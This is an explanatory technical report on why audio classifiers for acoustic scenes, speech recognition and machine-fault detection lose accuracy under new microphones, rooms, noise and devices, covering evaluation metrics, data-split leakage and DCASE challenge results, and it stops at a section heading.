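# Generalisation failures of audio classifiers in deployment: acoustic scenes, speech recognition and industrial anomaly detection

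## What do these audio systems do, and what changes when they are put to use?

An audio classifier is a program that assigns a sound recording to a category. Most are now neural networks, and training adjusts a network's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large collection of example recordings. The network usually does well on new recordings that resemble the examples, but often does much worse when the microphone, room, background noise or monitored machine differs. Researchers call this a failure of generalisation. It matters in practice because the people who install a system seldom control the conditions in which it has to work.

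The audio systems in this report identify the kind of place where a recording was made, transcribe speech, or detect faulty machines by their sound. Much of the research on places and machines is done through the DCASE Challenge (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events), a yearly public competition whose organisers score every entry on recordings with secret labels.

### Three tasks and their outputs

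Acoustic scene classification identifies the kind of place where a recording was made, choosing one label from a fixed list. *Acoustic Scene Classification* (Gharib, Derrar and colleagues, 2018) mentions mobile robots and phones that switch modes as uses. Such a phone could mute itself when its owner walks into a library. *A multi-device dataset for urban acoustic scene classification* (Mesaros, Heittola and Virtanen, 2018) set out the ten labels that became standard: airport, shopping mall, metro station, pedestrian street, public square, street with traffic, tram, bus, metro and urban park. A model limited to these labels must assign one of them even to a recording of a swimming pool. Acoustic scene classification was Task 1 of the DCASE challenge as recently as 2025, but a broader task, "heterogeneous audio classification", replaced it as Task 1 for 2026 (DCASE, 2026).

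Speech recognition turns speech into text, as when someone dictates a message to a phone. Most current recognisers do this by repeated classification. At each step, the model gives a probability to every entry in a fixed vocabulary of words or word pieces, and the software picks among the entries. A sentence is the result of a few dozen such classifications, each of which affects the next.

In anomalous sound detection, a microphone might record a ventilation fan in a factory. The model outputs an anomaly score, a single number that should rise as the fan's sound departs from normal. In *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*, Nishida, Harada and colleagues (2026) classify a sound as an "anomaly" if its score exceeds a threshold fixed beforehand, and as "normal" otherwise. Recordings of faulty machines are hard and costly to get, as *Handling Domain Shifts for Anomalous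 Sound Detection* (2025) explains, so developers usually train the model on normal sounds alone.

### What the model receives

Most of these models work on a picture of the sound, the log-mel spectrogram, instead of the raw wave. Software cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, measures the energy at each frequency in each slice, sums the energy within a few dozen or a few hundred frequency bands, and takes the logarithm. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does. Shulman (2026), in *EchoHawk*, gives the usual formula:

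mel(f) = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700)

This formula converts 1,000 hertz to about 1,000 mel, but 8,000 hertz to only about 2,840, so the bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. In the dataset that Gharib and colleagues describe, a ten-second clip is divided into 40-millisecond slices and 40 bands, which gives a grid of 40 by 501 numbers. A neural network can process this grid much like a photograph.

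The network's successive layers of arithmetic condense the grid into a shorter list of numbers, the embedding. Clips that the network treats as similar have embeddings that are close together. Training a good network from scratch takes a lot of audio, so many developers start from a pretrained encoder, a network that someone else has trained on a large general collection and whose embeddings are useful for other tasks. Schmid, Primus and colleagues (2025) report in *Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification with Device Information in the DCASE 2025 Challenge* that most teams in the 2025 scene task used encoders such as PaSST and BEATs as teachers for much smaller models, since the rules allowed only 128 kilobytes for a model's parameters.

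Two machine-sound systems show how an anomaly score can be computed. The official DCASE baseline is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. It takes five neighbouring slices of 128 bands each, or 640 numbers, and its score is the average squared difference between input and output. Because it is trained only on normal sounds, it should reproduce an unfamiliar sound badly. *GenRep with Multi-Branch Dual-Channel Inputs and Adaptive Pooling* (Huang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires no training. It computes embeddings with pretrained encoders and compares each test clip with its nearest neighbours among the normal clips. Both methods measure how unfamiliar a sound is, without any definition of a fault, so a new microphone or operating speed can also raise the score.

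### How researchers score them

Acoustic scene classifiers are scored by accuracy, the share of clips they label correctly. With ten equally common scenes, random guessing gives 10%. The DCASE organisers compute accuracy for each scene and then average the results, so that common scenes don't count more than rare ones.

The measure for speech recognition is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in the transcript divided by the number of words actually spoken. Suppose the speaker says the ten words "Please turn down the heating in the kitchen before dinner", and the recogniser writes "Please turn down the eating in kitchen before the dinner". One word is wrong ("eating"), one is missing ("the" before "kitchen") and one is added ("the" before "dinner"), so the WER is 3/10, or 30%. Because added words count as errors, the WER can exceed 100%. A recogniser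 that turns "yes" into "yes it is" has a WER of 200%. All errors count equally, so leaving out "not" raises the WER by the same amount as leaving out "the".

Accuracy is a poor measure for machine monitoring. If one clip in a hundred is faulty, a detector that labels every clip "normal" is 99% accurate but detects no faults. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) point out this weakness for bearing faults in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*. Researchers therefore prefer the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detected faults against false alarms as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty clip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 50%. Suppose three normal clips score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and three faulty clips score 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The faulty clip scores higher in eight of the nine possible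 pairs, all except 0.5 against 0.7, so the AUC is 8/9, or 89%.

If every alarm stops a factory's production line, the thresholds that matter most are those high enough to make false alarms rare. Partial AUC covers only that range. Nishida and colleagues set the limit at a false-alarm rate of 10%, so only the highest-scoring tenth of the normal clips enters the comparison, or ten clips if the test set has 100 normal ones. The example with three normal clips is too small for a 10% limit, but a limit of one third works the same way. Only the normal clip at 0.7 remains, two of the three faulty clips score higher, and the partial AUC is 67%. On this raw scale, guessing gives about 5% at the 10% limit instead of 50%. The challenge's published figures for weak detectors are nevertheless near 50%, which is consistent with rescaling the score so that guessing again gives 50%.

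The AUC does not account for the choice of threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.45 catches all three faults but raises one false alarm, while 0.75 catches two with no false alarms. An installer has to choose the threshold in advance, usually without any recordings of faults to test it on.

### What can change

The acoustic condition of a recording is everything that affects it apart from what the system should recognise. Recordings made under one set of conditions form a domain. The source domain is the one the training data cover well. The target domain is a different one in which the system must also work, and domain shift is the difference between the two. For each machine type in the 2026 challenge, the training data contain 990 normal clips from the source domain and ten from the target domain.

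Some changes happen between the sound and the recorded file. Koutini, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues (2021) note in *Over-Parameterization and Generalization in Audio Classification* that devices differ in loudness, in the range of volume they can capture, and in their response to particular frequencies. Mesaros and colleagues recorded the same moments with four devices at once: microphones worn in the ears, a Samsung phone held at chest height, an iPhone on one backpack strap and a GoPro on the other. The room adds echo, distance weakens the wanted sound, and noise covers it. Transmission can remove part of the sound, as a telephone line does to a voice. Audio may also be compressed before analysis, as the GoPro's was.

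The source of the sound can also change while the correct answer stays the same. Trams in Helsinki and Vienna may sound different, but both should be classified as trams, and a healthy gearbox is still healthy under heavy load. Nishida and colleagues list changes in operating speed, machine load and heating temperature alongside changes in microphone arrangement and environmental noise. The passage of time can be enough to reduce performance. For the 2017 challenge, the organisers recorded the final test set in similar places about a year after the training data, and every system did markedly worse on it.

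Developers can respond with domain adaptation or domain generalisation. Domain adaptation adjusts a trained model to one known new domain, for instance by further training on a few recordings from the new microphone. The adjusted model may then do worse in its original domain. Domain generalisation aims for one model that works across domains without information about which one a recording comes from. For machine sounds, this also means using one threshold for all domains. The DCASE task is less strict than the term suggests, because entrants receive ten normal clips from the target domain. The 2021 edition, which tested adaptation, supplied three such clips and identified the domain of each test clip. In the 2025 scene task, the organisers disclosed the recording device, so entrants could combine both approaches, using a specialised model for each device in the training data and a general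 model for the rest.

### Why a random split hides the change

To estimate how a model will do on new recordings, researchers set aside part of their data as a test set. The simplest way is to draw, say, 30% of the clips at random. This is unreliable for audio because clips are rarely independent of one another. Mesaros and colleagues recorded five to six minutes at each location and cut the recordings into ten-second clips, giving thirty or more per location. With a random draw, practically every test clip would share its street, afternoon and microphone with clips in the training set, so a model could score well by recognising the street. To prevent this, they numbered the locations and put all the clips from each one in either the training set or the test set.

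This effect inflated an early result in scene classification. In 2007, a simple statistical model scored 96% on sounds of Parisian avenues, streets, markets and parks. Lagrange, Lafay and colleagues (2014), in *The bag-of-frames approach*, repeated the work and got the same score, but the data consisted of 16 recordings cut into 78 pieces. When they left the recordings whole, the score fell to 71%, and on two more varied collections it averaged 48%.

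In later cases, the size of the drop in performance varies widely. Shulman studied 1,332 drone recordings from only 257 sessions. When he kept each session's files on the same side of the train/test split, one detector's hit rate at 5% false alarms fell from 93.7% to 87.5%. The drop can be far larger for underwater recordings of ships. In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) measured 89% accuracy on an existing dataset with a random split and 42% with whole ships held out. Part of that drop probably occurs because the dataset has only 93 ships, five of them tankers, so holding some out leaves the model less variety to learn from. On their own, more varied collection of 3,175 ships, the same model's accuracy fell from 83% to 67%.

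Vieira and colleagues removed this ambiguity by training a model once and changing only the test set. Their data are vibration signals from ball and roller bearings rather than microphone recordings, but the same reasoning applies equally to audio. The results below come from a Paderborn University dataset and cover two forms of input, the raw signal and the envelope spectrum, which brings out the regular knocking that a damaged bearing produces.

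| Test recordings | AUC, raw signal | AUC, envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Bearings absent from training | 54% | 77% |
| Training bearings, new speed or load | 87% | 88% |
| Training bearings, repeat measurement | 99% | 100% |
| Final quarter of the training recordings | 99% | 100% |

With the raw signal, the model was close to guessing on new bearings but nearly perfect on familiar ones. The averages for new bearings are rough, with a standard deviation of 18 points across 20 splits for the raw signal, but the gap between new and familiar bearings is much larger than that. Readers also can't tell from the easy tests which input is better. In the test at a new speed or load (second row), the model could still benefit from having trained on the same physical bearing. Many papers on bearings rely on this kind of test, which looks demanding.

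A reliable test therefore holds out all recordings from some of the devices, cities or machines, whichever will be new in use. The 2025 scene challenge tested on five devices and two cities that were absent from the training data. *Robust Feature Learning on Long-Duration Sounds for Acoustic Scene Classification* (2021) found the official split too limited, with only one unseen city, and used a new one that reserved Lisbon, Helsinki and Barcelona for the test. What to hold out depends on the intended use. A detector that will monitor only one machine can fairly be tested on later recordings of that machine, ideally from other days, but that test is not enough for a product sold to many factories. Sometimes the records needed for a suitable split do not exist. *Global birdsong embeddings enable superior transfer learning for bioacoustic classification* (2023) describes separating whole recording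 sites as ideal, but reports that missing information made this impossible for some of its datasets.

*Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation* (Liu, Spence and Prud'hommeaux, 2022) provides a counterexample from speech recognition. It compared ways of splitting small collections of recordings in five languages. Averaged over all speakers or recording sessions, holding one out gave about the same word error rate (WER) as random splits. But WER for single speakers varied by 13 points in Iban and 55 in Fongbe, so a test with one held-out speaker can greatly overstate or understate the error. The results probably differ from those for ships and bearings because a ship always belongs to the same class, so a classifier can get the class right by recognising the ship, whereas recognising a speaker's voice does not reveal which words come next.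 A new speaker in the same collection is also a smaller change than a new room or telephone line.

Holding out several units and reporting the results for each one separately guards against both errors. *Fairness and underspecification in acoustic scene classification* (Schuller, 2021) found large differences in accuracy between cities, devices and, above all, recording locations in every type of scene model it examined. The usual single accuracy figure averages out these differences.

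## How do a microphone, a room and background noise alter what the model receives?

On its way to the model, a sound passes through a room and a microphone, and other sounds join it. Haeb-Umbach, Heymann and colleagues (2020), in *Far-Field Automatic Speech Recognition*, describe the result with an equation that, for one source and one microphone, reads:

recorded sound = (impulse response ∗ source) + noise

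The impulse response is what the recording would contain if the source made a single click: the click, as altered by the microphone, followed by its echoes. The star stands for convolution, in which each instant of the source starts a copy of the impulse response, scaled to the strength of the sound at that instant, and the copies add up. If a click comes back at half strength after 20 milliseconds, so does every word and every beat of a fan. The impulse response is fixed in the equation, which is a fair approximation for a few seconds of speech, although the real response changes when the speaker moves or even when the room temperature changes.

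Engineers measure levels in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which an increase of 10 dB means ten times the energy, 6 dB about four times and 3 dB about twice.

### Microphones shift each band by a constant

A microphone responds more strongly to some frequencies than to others. Its impulse response usually lasts much less than one slice of the spectrogram (25 milliseconds in *Robust Feature Learning on Long-Duration Sounds for Acoustic Scene Classification*), so nearly all of its effect on a sound stays within the slice that contains the sound. Convolution then reduces to multiplication. At each frequency f and time t, the recorded energy is the source's energy times a factor that depends only on the microphone:

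|Y(t, f)|² ≈ |H(f)|² × |X(t, f)|²

The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log |Y(t, f)|² ≈ log |H(f)|² + log |X(t, f)|²

The first term on the right does not change over time. A new microphone therefore adds a constant to each frequency band, positive where it is more sensitive than the old one and negative where it is less sensitive. In a mel band the shift is only approximately constant, because the band pools many frequencies. If the microphone's response varies within the band, the shift depends on which frequencies the sound occupies at that moment. The wide bands at high frequencies are the most susceptible.

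If a phone picks up 6 dB less in one band than the training microphone did, it delivers about a quarter of the energy, and the natural logarithm of that energy falls by 1.38. A linear classifier multiplies each input, here the log energy in a band, by a weight and adds up the results. With a weight of 0.5 on this band, its score falls by 0.69. In logistic regression the score is the logarithm of the odds, so the odds halve. The same tram sound that had a 60% chance of being a tram with the training microphone now scores 43%, and the classifier wrongly rejects it.

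Shifts in other bands can add to this one or cancel it, depending on their weights. A longer recording doesn't help, since averaging over slices removes random errors but not an error that is the same in every slice. Neural networks are nonlinear, but their first layer computes the same kind of weighted sum, and later layers may dampen or amplify the shift.

The shift alone removes very little information. The microphone weakens the tram and the street noise in the band equally, so the difference between them stays the same, and adding 1.38 back restores the original values. Information is lost only where the sound falls below the microphone's electronic hiss. Developers can therefore correct for microphones by normalising each band, or prepare a model by training it on artificially shifted data.

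*Spectrum Correction* (Kośmider, 2021) splits the multiplying factor into one part for the device and one for the surroundings. Subtracting each band's average over the clip removes both parts. This is useful for speech recognition, but a scene classifier may need the part for the surroundings, because the acoustics of a metro station help to identify it.

Kośmider calls the linear model naive because it leaves out nonlinear and phase distortions, but finds that it works well in practice. Koutini and colleagues describe the recording device as a nonlinear transformation. The two descriptions probably fit different parts of the equipment. A microphone is close to linear at ordinary sound levels, but overload and the automatic processing in many phones are nonlinear.

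### Noise fills in the quiet parts

Noise adds to the source instead of multiplying it, so the logarithm cannot separate the two. If x and n are the natural logarithms of the source's energy and the noise's energy in a band, the recorded value is approximately

log(eˣ + eⁿ)

Noise at 50 dB in both bands raises a band where the source is at 60 dB to 60.4 dB, and one where the source is at 40 dB to 50.4 dB. The difference between the bands shrinks from 20 dB to 10 dB. Because the increase depends on the source level, it can't be described as a constant number of decibels.

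The quiet band also barely responds to changes in the source. If the source becomes 1 dB louder, the recorded level rises by only 0.1 dB there, against 0.9 dB in the loud band. Subtracting an estimate of the noise doesn't reliably recover the source. In the quiet band the noise has ten times the energy of the source, so an estimate that is 10% too high removes the source entirely, and one that is 10% too low doubles it. Most real noise fluctuates by more than 10% from one slice to the next.

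Adding the energies is an approximation, because two sound waves can reinforce or cancel each other, depending on how their peaks line up. To account for this, *Monaural Multi-Talker Speech Recognition using Factorial Speech Processing Models* (2016) adds the term 2α·e^((x+n)/2) inside the logarithm and treats α as random. At a single frequency α can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so a 60 dB source and 50 dB of noise can produce any level from 56.7 to 62.4 dB. Averaging over the many frequencies in a wide mel band brings α closer to zero.

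The same noise does more harm when the talker is farther from the microphone. *Open-loop multi-channel inversion of room impulse response* (Lee, Goudeseune and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2011) describes the standard method for simulating rooms, in which the strength of a sound wave is inversely proportional to the length of its path. Each doubling of the distance therefore lowers the level by 6 dB. If a talker moves from one metre to four metres from the microphone, a frequency band of their speech drops from 60 dB to 48 dB, while a refrigerator's hum in that band stays at 50 dB and now masks the speech.

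The usual summary of noisy conditions is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the level of the wanted sound minus the level of the noise, in decibels. SNR does not show which frequencies the noise covers. A low hum and a broad hiss can have the same SNR, but the hiss masks far more consonants. *Lessons Learned from the URGENT 2024 Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2025), a review of a competition for software that cleans up speech, lists strong noise across a wide frequency range among the hardest cases and finds that SNR is often a misleading measure of difficulty. What counts as noise also depends on the task. A scene classifier has to recognise the background, so a voice close to the microphone interferes.

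### Echo carries earlier sounds into later slices

A room's impulse response lasts much longer than a microphone's. The standard measure of its length is the reverberation time, or RT60, which is the time the sound energy takes to fall by 60 dB, to a millionth of its initial value. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues give an RT60 of 0.3 to 0.7 seconds for a typical living room, compared with 25 to 128 milliseconds for an analysis slice.

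In a livelier room with an RT60 of 0.8 seconds, the echo fades by 75 dB per second, so after 100 milliseconds it is only 7.5 dB weaker. If a new slice starts every 10 milliseconds, a sound leaves traces in the next 80 slices before its echo has dropped by 60 dB.

Multiplication by a fixed factor no longer describes this, as Li, Girin and Horaud (2019), in *Expectation-Maximization for Speech Source Separation Using Convolutive Transfer Function*, explain. They replace it with a sum over the current slice and many earlier ones, computed separately at each frequency:

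Y(t, f) ≈ H(0, f)·X(t, f) + H(1, f)·X(t−1, f) + H(2, f)·X(t−2, f) + …

The logarithm of this sum does not split into a constant and the source. A version of the formula that uses only magnitudes also works quite well. *Speech Dereverberation Using Nonnegative Convolutive Transfer Function and Spectro temporal Modeling* (2017) applied it to a measured room with an RT60 of about 0.68 seconds and got a good, slightly smoothed copy of the actual spectrogram.

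RT60 measures how quickly the echo decays, but not how strong it is relative to the sound that arrives directly. Acousticians measure that with the direct-to-reverberant ratio (DRR), the energy of the direct sound divided by the energy of the reflections, in decibels. To calculate it, they have to decide where the direct sound ends. *Joint Estimation of Reverberation Time and Direct-to-Reverberation Ratio from Speech* (2015) used reference values calculated by treating everything within 8 milliseconds of the main peak as direct. RT60 and DRR vary with frequency, so an echo can be long in one band and short in another.

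A constant correction cannot remove the effect of echo, because the error depends on the sounds that came before. For example, at a DRR of 0 dB, direct sound and echo are equally strong, so a long vowel with 60 dB of direct sound in a band is recorded at 63 dB. If a consonant puts 40 dB into the same band 100 milliseconds after the vowel stops, and the RT60 is 0.8 seconds, the vowel's echo is still at 52.5 dB and the total is 52.7 dB. The recorded level is 3 dB too high for the vowel and almost 13 dB too high for the consonant. After a long silence, the same consonant would need hardly any correction.

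RT60 depends mainly on the room, and DRR largely on where the microphone stands. The direct sound loses 6 dB with each doubling of distance, while the echo is about equally loud throughout a room, so DRR falls by roughly 6 dB. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) test the two separately in *Back to Basics*. For one set of speech recordings, they simulate RT60 values of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 seconds. For another, they keep the room the same and move the microphone from 4 to 8 and then 16 metres. In *RIR-Mega-Speech*, Goswami (2026) found that speech recognisers' errors rise with RT60 and fall with DRR.

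Only the later reflections in an echo are harmful. According to Haeb-Umbach and colleagues, reflections that arrive within about 50 milliseconds make speech easier to understand than the direct sound alone, and they also help speech recognisers.

In principle a filter could reverse the echo, but with one microphone there is seldom an exact inverse that uses only sound that has already arrived and whose output doesn't grow without limit. Lee and colleagues cite a finding that, in a small room, an exact inverse meets both conditions only if the walls reflect less than about 37% of a wave's strength, which is rare. A filter that is allowed a delay can closely approximate the inverse.

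They tried this for a virtual-reality system that had to cancel echoes at the listener's ears, using a plywood cube two metres wide. They computed the inverse from a simulation of the cube. When they applied it to the simulation itself in a simple example, the remaining error was more than 50 dB below the signal. On impulse responses measured in the real cube, the method reduced the echo by at most 10 dB, mainly because the simulation differed slightly from the real cube.

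An extra channel, such as a second microphone, makes it possible to invert the room's effect exactly in most rooms. But *Multichannel Online Dereverberation based on Spectral Magnitude Inverse Filtering* (2018) describes how designers have had to leave in some early reflections to make the method tolerate microphone noise and errors in the impulse response. A deployed system rarely has the impulse response. Bahrman, Fontaine and colleagues (2024), in *Speech dereverberation constrained on room impulse response characteristics*, call the problem ill-posed in that case, because many combinations of voice and room could have produced the same recording.

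### Clipping, phone lines and automatic volume

The equation at the start of this section assumes that doubling the source doubles its contribution to the recording. Equipment breaks this rule when a sound exceeds the largest value it can represent. Gaultier, Kitić and colleagues (2020), in *Sparsity-based audio declipping methods*, describe such clipping with a limit τ:

y = x if |x| ≤ τ; otherwise y = τ or −τ, with the sign of x

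Clipping leaves samples within the limit τ unchanged. For the others, the recording shows only that they were at least as large as τ. *Flexible framework for audio reconstruction* (2020) notes that flattening the peaks also creates energy at multiples of the original frequencies. If clipping turns a 500-hertz tone almost into a square wave, a new tone appears at 1,500 hertz, only about 9.5 dB weaker than the 500-hertz tone, in a band where the source may have had no energy at all. Gaultier and colleagues note that at the same limit, a signal with a few brief peaks loses few samples, while one whose values are more evenly spread loses many.

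A telephone line removes part of the sound altogether. Tay and colleagues simulate calls by reducing speech to 8,000 samples per second, which can represent frequencies only up to 4,000 hertz, and then converting it back to 16,000. The resulting file has the usual format, but the upper half of its frequency range is nearly empty. That half, from 4,000 to 8,000 hertz, covers 31 of the 128 mel bands, or about a quarter. The logarithm of almost no energy is a large negative number, so a model trained on full-range recordings receives values in those bands that were rare or absent in its training data. This loss is linear, like a microphone's, but it multiplies the upper frequencies by a factor so close to zero that no correction can restore them.

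The line also compresses the remaining sound with a codec, a method for storing or sending sound with less data. The landline standard G.711 rounds every sample to one of 256 levels, spaced closely for quiet sounds and widely for loud ones. The older mobile standard GSM sends the settings of a filter that imitates the vocal tract, along with a coarse version of the signal that drives the filter. Such methods suit clean speech. According to *Speex* (2016), the documentation for a free speech codec, speech codecs in general tend to do poorly on noisy input and to amplify the noise, so a noisy room and a phone line together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

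Internet calls may also lose packets, the short pieces in which sound travels, which leaves gaps. Software can fill gaps and empty frequency bands with sound that is plausible but may be wrong. *Rethinking Training Targets, Architectures and Data Quality for Universal Speech Enhancement* (2026) reports that the speech sounds reconstructed after long gaps are often incorrect. The 2025 URGENT competition used recordings with up to five distortions each (Saijo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge*). Listeners gave the top rating, 3.69 out of 5, to a system that generates new speech, and rated the untreated recordings 2.13. But a speech recogniser got 68% of the characters right on that system's output and 73% on the untreated recordings.

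Automatic gain control turns the volume up when the input is quiet and down when it is loud. Voice software uses it because recording levels vary greatly between devices. *An Ultra-low Power RNN Classifier for Always-On Voice Wake-Up Detection* (2021) describes a version for a sensor that detects the start of speech. Its gain ranges from 0 to 30 dB in steps of 6 dB, and rises one step when the signal has stayed low for about 30 milliseconds. Each step up adds 1.38 to the natural-log energy of every band. Unlike a microphone's shift, this shift changes during the recording and depends on the preceding sound, so the same word gets a different gain after a silence than after a shout. In a factory, automatic gain control could hide a fault whose main symptom is that the machine gets louder.

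A dynamic range compressor, common in broadcasting and music production, adjusts the gain continuously. With a ratio of 4, it reduces a peak 20 dB above its threshold to 5 dB above it. *Black-Box Optimization for Identifying and Inverting Audio Dynamic Range Control Effects* (Sun, Fourer and Maaref, 2026) tested how far compression can be reversed on 750 compressed music samples. Even with the true settings, reversal only halved the average distance from the original on three measures of loudness distribution, from 2.62 to 1.30. Without the settings, the problem is ambiguous because a recording with varied loudness under strong compression can resemble one with even loudness under weak compression. The wake-up sensor avoids this ambiguity by passing its current gain to the classifier as an extra input.

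| Change | Effect on the log-mel spectrogram | Can it be undone in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Different microphone | Nearly constant shift in each band | Yes, where the sound stays above the microphone's own noise |
| Background noise | Quiet parts rise towards the noise level; loud parts hardly change | Only in part; detail well below the noise is lost |
| Greater distance | Source weakens while noise and late echo stay about the same | The level, yes; the lost margin over noise, no |
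| Echo | Each slice also contains sound from many earlier slices | Nearly, with an accurate impulse response and little noise; exactly in most rooms with an extra microphone |
| Clipping | Loud moments lose their peaks and gain energy at higher frequencies | No; only a minimum size for each lost sample remains |
| Sampling at 8,000 per second | Bands above 4,000 hertz are almost empty | No |
| Speech codec | Errors that vary with the sound, often worse in noise | No |
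| Lost packets | Gaps across all bands | No, unless the sender transmits the missing pieces again |
| Automatic gain control | Same shift in all bands, changing over time | Yes, if the device stores its gain and the signal stays above the noise; otherwise ambiguous |
| Dynamic range compression | Differences between loud and quiet moments shrink | Largely, with the exact settings; otherwise ambiguous |

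## How much accuracy do acoustic scene classifiers lose on new devices and in new cities?

The scene classifier that won the 2025 DCASE challenge reached 64.1% accuracy on devices from its training data and 56.2% on new ones. Its accuracy was no lower in new cities. But in another 2025 challenge, on recordings from China, one team measured 89.0% accuracy in cities from the training data and 38.5% in others.

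### The TAU recordings

Almost all the evidence on devices comes from TAU Urban Acoustic Scenes, which keeps the ten scenes in the dataset of Mesaros and colleagues but extends it from six European cities to twelve. The cities are Amsterdam, Barcelona, Helsinki, Lisbon, London, Lyon, Madrid, Milan, Paris, Prague, Stockholm and Vienna. The organisers label the four recorders A (the pair of in-ear microphones), B (the Samsung phone), C (the iPhone) and D (the GoPro). All four recorded at the same time, so differences in street noise cannot explain a lower score on B than on A, although where the person carried each device can.

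Ten further devices, S1 to S10, are simulated. In *Acoustic scene classification in DCASE 2020 Challenge*, Heittola, Mesaros and Virtanen (2020) convolve a recording from device A with an impulse response measured on a real mobile device, then apply dynamic range compression with settings specific to that device. This imitates a different microphone and some automatic volume processing, but not lossy audio compression or the effect of wearing the recorder in a different position.

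According to DCASE's *Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification with Device Information* (2025), entrants could train on 34,900 one-second clips, less than ten hours of sound, as well as on approved outside datasets. The clips come from ten cities and six devices (A, B, C and S1 to S3), with 73% from device A. The final test has about 37 hours of audio from those ten cities and two more, and it adds five new devices, D and S7 to S10. All the test audio comes from new locations, including the clips from known cities and devices.

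### The device tasks of 2018 to 2020

For the first device task, in 2018, Mesaros and colleagues trained a baseline only on recordings from device A. It scored 63.6% on A, an average of 47.6% on B and C, and 27.5% on D, a GoPro. On D, the model recognised 78.5% of the shopping malls and 65.3% of the metro stations, but fewer than 1% of the public squares and none of the pedestrian streets. It probably assigned most GoPro clips to a few indoor scenes. The organisers suspected that the GoPro's compressed audio format caused the errors.

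A year later, entrants had some training data from B and C, and the ranking used only those two devices. *Acoustic Scene Classification in DCASE 2019 Challenge* (Mesaros, Heittola and Virtanen, 2019) reports 75.3% accuracy for the winner and 74.9% for the runner-up. On D, which was absent from the training data, the same two systems scored 38.6% and 65.2%. The winner's method depended on a correction calculated for each known device, which probably explains its much lower accuracy on D. For a new device resembling D, the runner-up would have been the better choice.

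The 2020 task introduced the simulated devices and included accuracy on new devices in the ranking. The winner scored 78.1% on known devices and 74.6% on new ones, a loss of 3.5 points. The baseline, which had no way to handle different devices, fell from 63.1% to 37.2%. Entrants worked with ten-second clips and no limit on model size, and nine of the ten best teams combined several networks.

### Known and new devices in 2025

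Scores in 2025 were lower on every device, largely because the task was harder. Clips lasted one second instead of ten, and the training set was a quarter of its earlier size. A model had to fit its parameters into 128 kilobytes and use at most 30 million multiply-and-add operations per clip, about what a small microcontroller can handle. These limits rule out networks as large as the winner of the 2019 single-device task, which had 48 million parameters. The baseline has 61,148, which take up 122 kilobytes at two bytes each.

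DCASE (2025) published separate scores for devices and cities. The table lists each team's best entry in order of overall accuracy, labelled with the name in its entry code.

| Team | Known devices | New devices | Seen cities | New cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karasin | 64.1% | 56.2% | 61.4% | 62.1% |
| Tan | 62.2% | 55.4% | 60.3% | 58.5% |
| Luo | 61.9% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 57.9% |
| Zhang | 60.8% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 58.3% |
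| Chang | 61.4% | 54.1% | 59.2% | 58.1% |
| Li | 60.5% | 55.5% | 58.9% | 58.5% |
| Ramezanee | 59.8% | 54.1% | 58.2% | 57.0% |
| Jeong | 60.3% | 53.0% | 58.1% | 57.0% |
| Chen | 58.5% | 52.8% | 57.1% | 54.7% |
| Krishna | 58.2% | 51.8% | 56.4% | 54.7% |
| Zhou | 60.0% | 46.6% | 55.5% | 55.6% |
| Baseline | 55.4% | 49.0% | 53.3% | 53.0% |
| Han | 33.2% | 31.4% | 32.3% | 33.9% |

Leaving out the last team, accuracy falls by between 4.6 points (Zhang) and 13.4 points (Zhou) on new devices. Han's system had scored 54.1% on the public test data but did badly here even on known devices, so something other than the change of device went wrong, perhaps a mistake in the submission.

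Part of the gap comes from higher accuracy on known devices, because most teams used a specialised model for each of them and a general model only for the rest. Schmid and colleagues found that, on the public test data, specialisation raised the baseline's average accuracy on the six known devices from 53.1% to 54.8%. Accuracy on the other devices did not change, since they still used the general model. The first and third entries from Ramezanee's team have identical scores on every new device, averaging 54.1%, so they evidently used the same general model there. On known devices the first scored 54.8% and the third 59.8%, which widened the gap from 0.7 to 5.7 points. The three teams that built no specialised models (Zhang, Li and Chen) had gaps of 4.6, 5.0 and 5.7 points, at the low end of the range. The gap is therefore a poor basis for comparing entries, and the score on new devices is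 more useful to someone who expects unfamiliar devices.

The averages also hide a large spread among devices:

| Device | Training clips | Baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (in-ear microphones) | 25,520 | 64.8% | 70.6% |
| B (Samsung phone) | 1,900 | 57.2% | 64.6% |
| C (iPhone) | 1,920 | 59.9% | 65.7% |
| S1 (simulated) | 1,840 | 48.9% | 60.2% |
| S2 (simulated) | 1,850 | 48.7% | 59.8% |
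| S3 (simulated) | 1,870 | 52.7% | 63.9% |
| S7 (simulated) | 0 | 51.6% | 60.9% |
| S8 (simulated) | 0 | 48.8% | 58.0% |
| S9 (simulated) | 0 | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| S10 (simulated) | 0 | 51.7% | 56.1% |
| D (GoPro) | 0 | 47.5% | 47.5% |

The loss is much smaller among simulated devices alone. The winner averaged 61.3% on the three known simulated devices and 58.3% on the four new ones, a difference of 3 points instead of 8. The baseline lost less than one point. Most of the winner's overall gap comes from the real devices. Device A, which recorded nearly three quarters of the training clips, raises the average for known devices, and device D lowers the average for new ones.

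The winner beat the baseline by 4 to 13 points on every device except D, a GoPro and the only unfamiliar real device, where both scored 47.5%. Its improvements did carry over to unfamiliar simulated devices. Luo's system, third overall, scored between 56% and 60% on the four new simulated devices but only 42.1% on D, worse than the baseline. Li's team had the best result on D, 53.0%. Simulated devices evidently test a narrower range of changes than new hardware can introduce. But one camera is weak evidence about new hardware in general. The GoPro may be unusually hard, and how much of its low score comes from poorer recordings is a separate question.

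### Training on one device only

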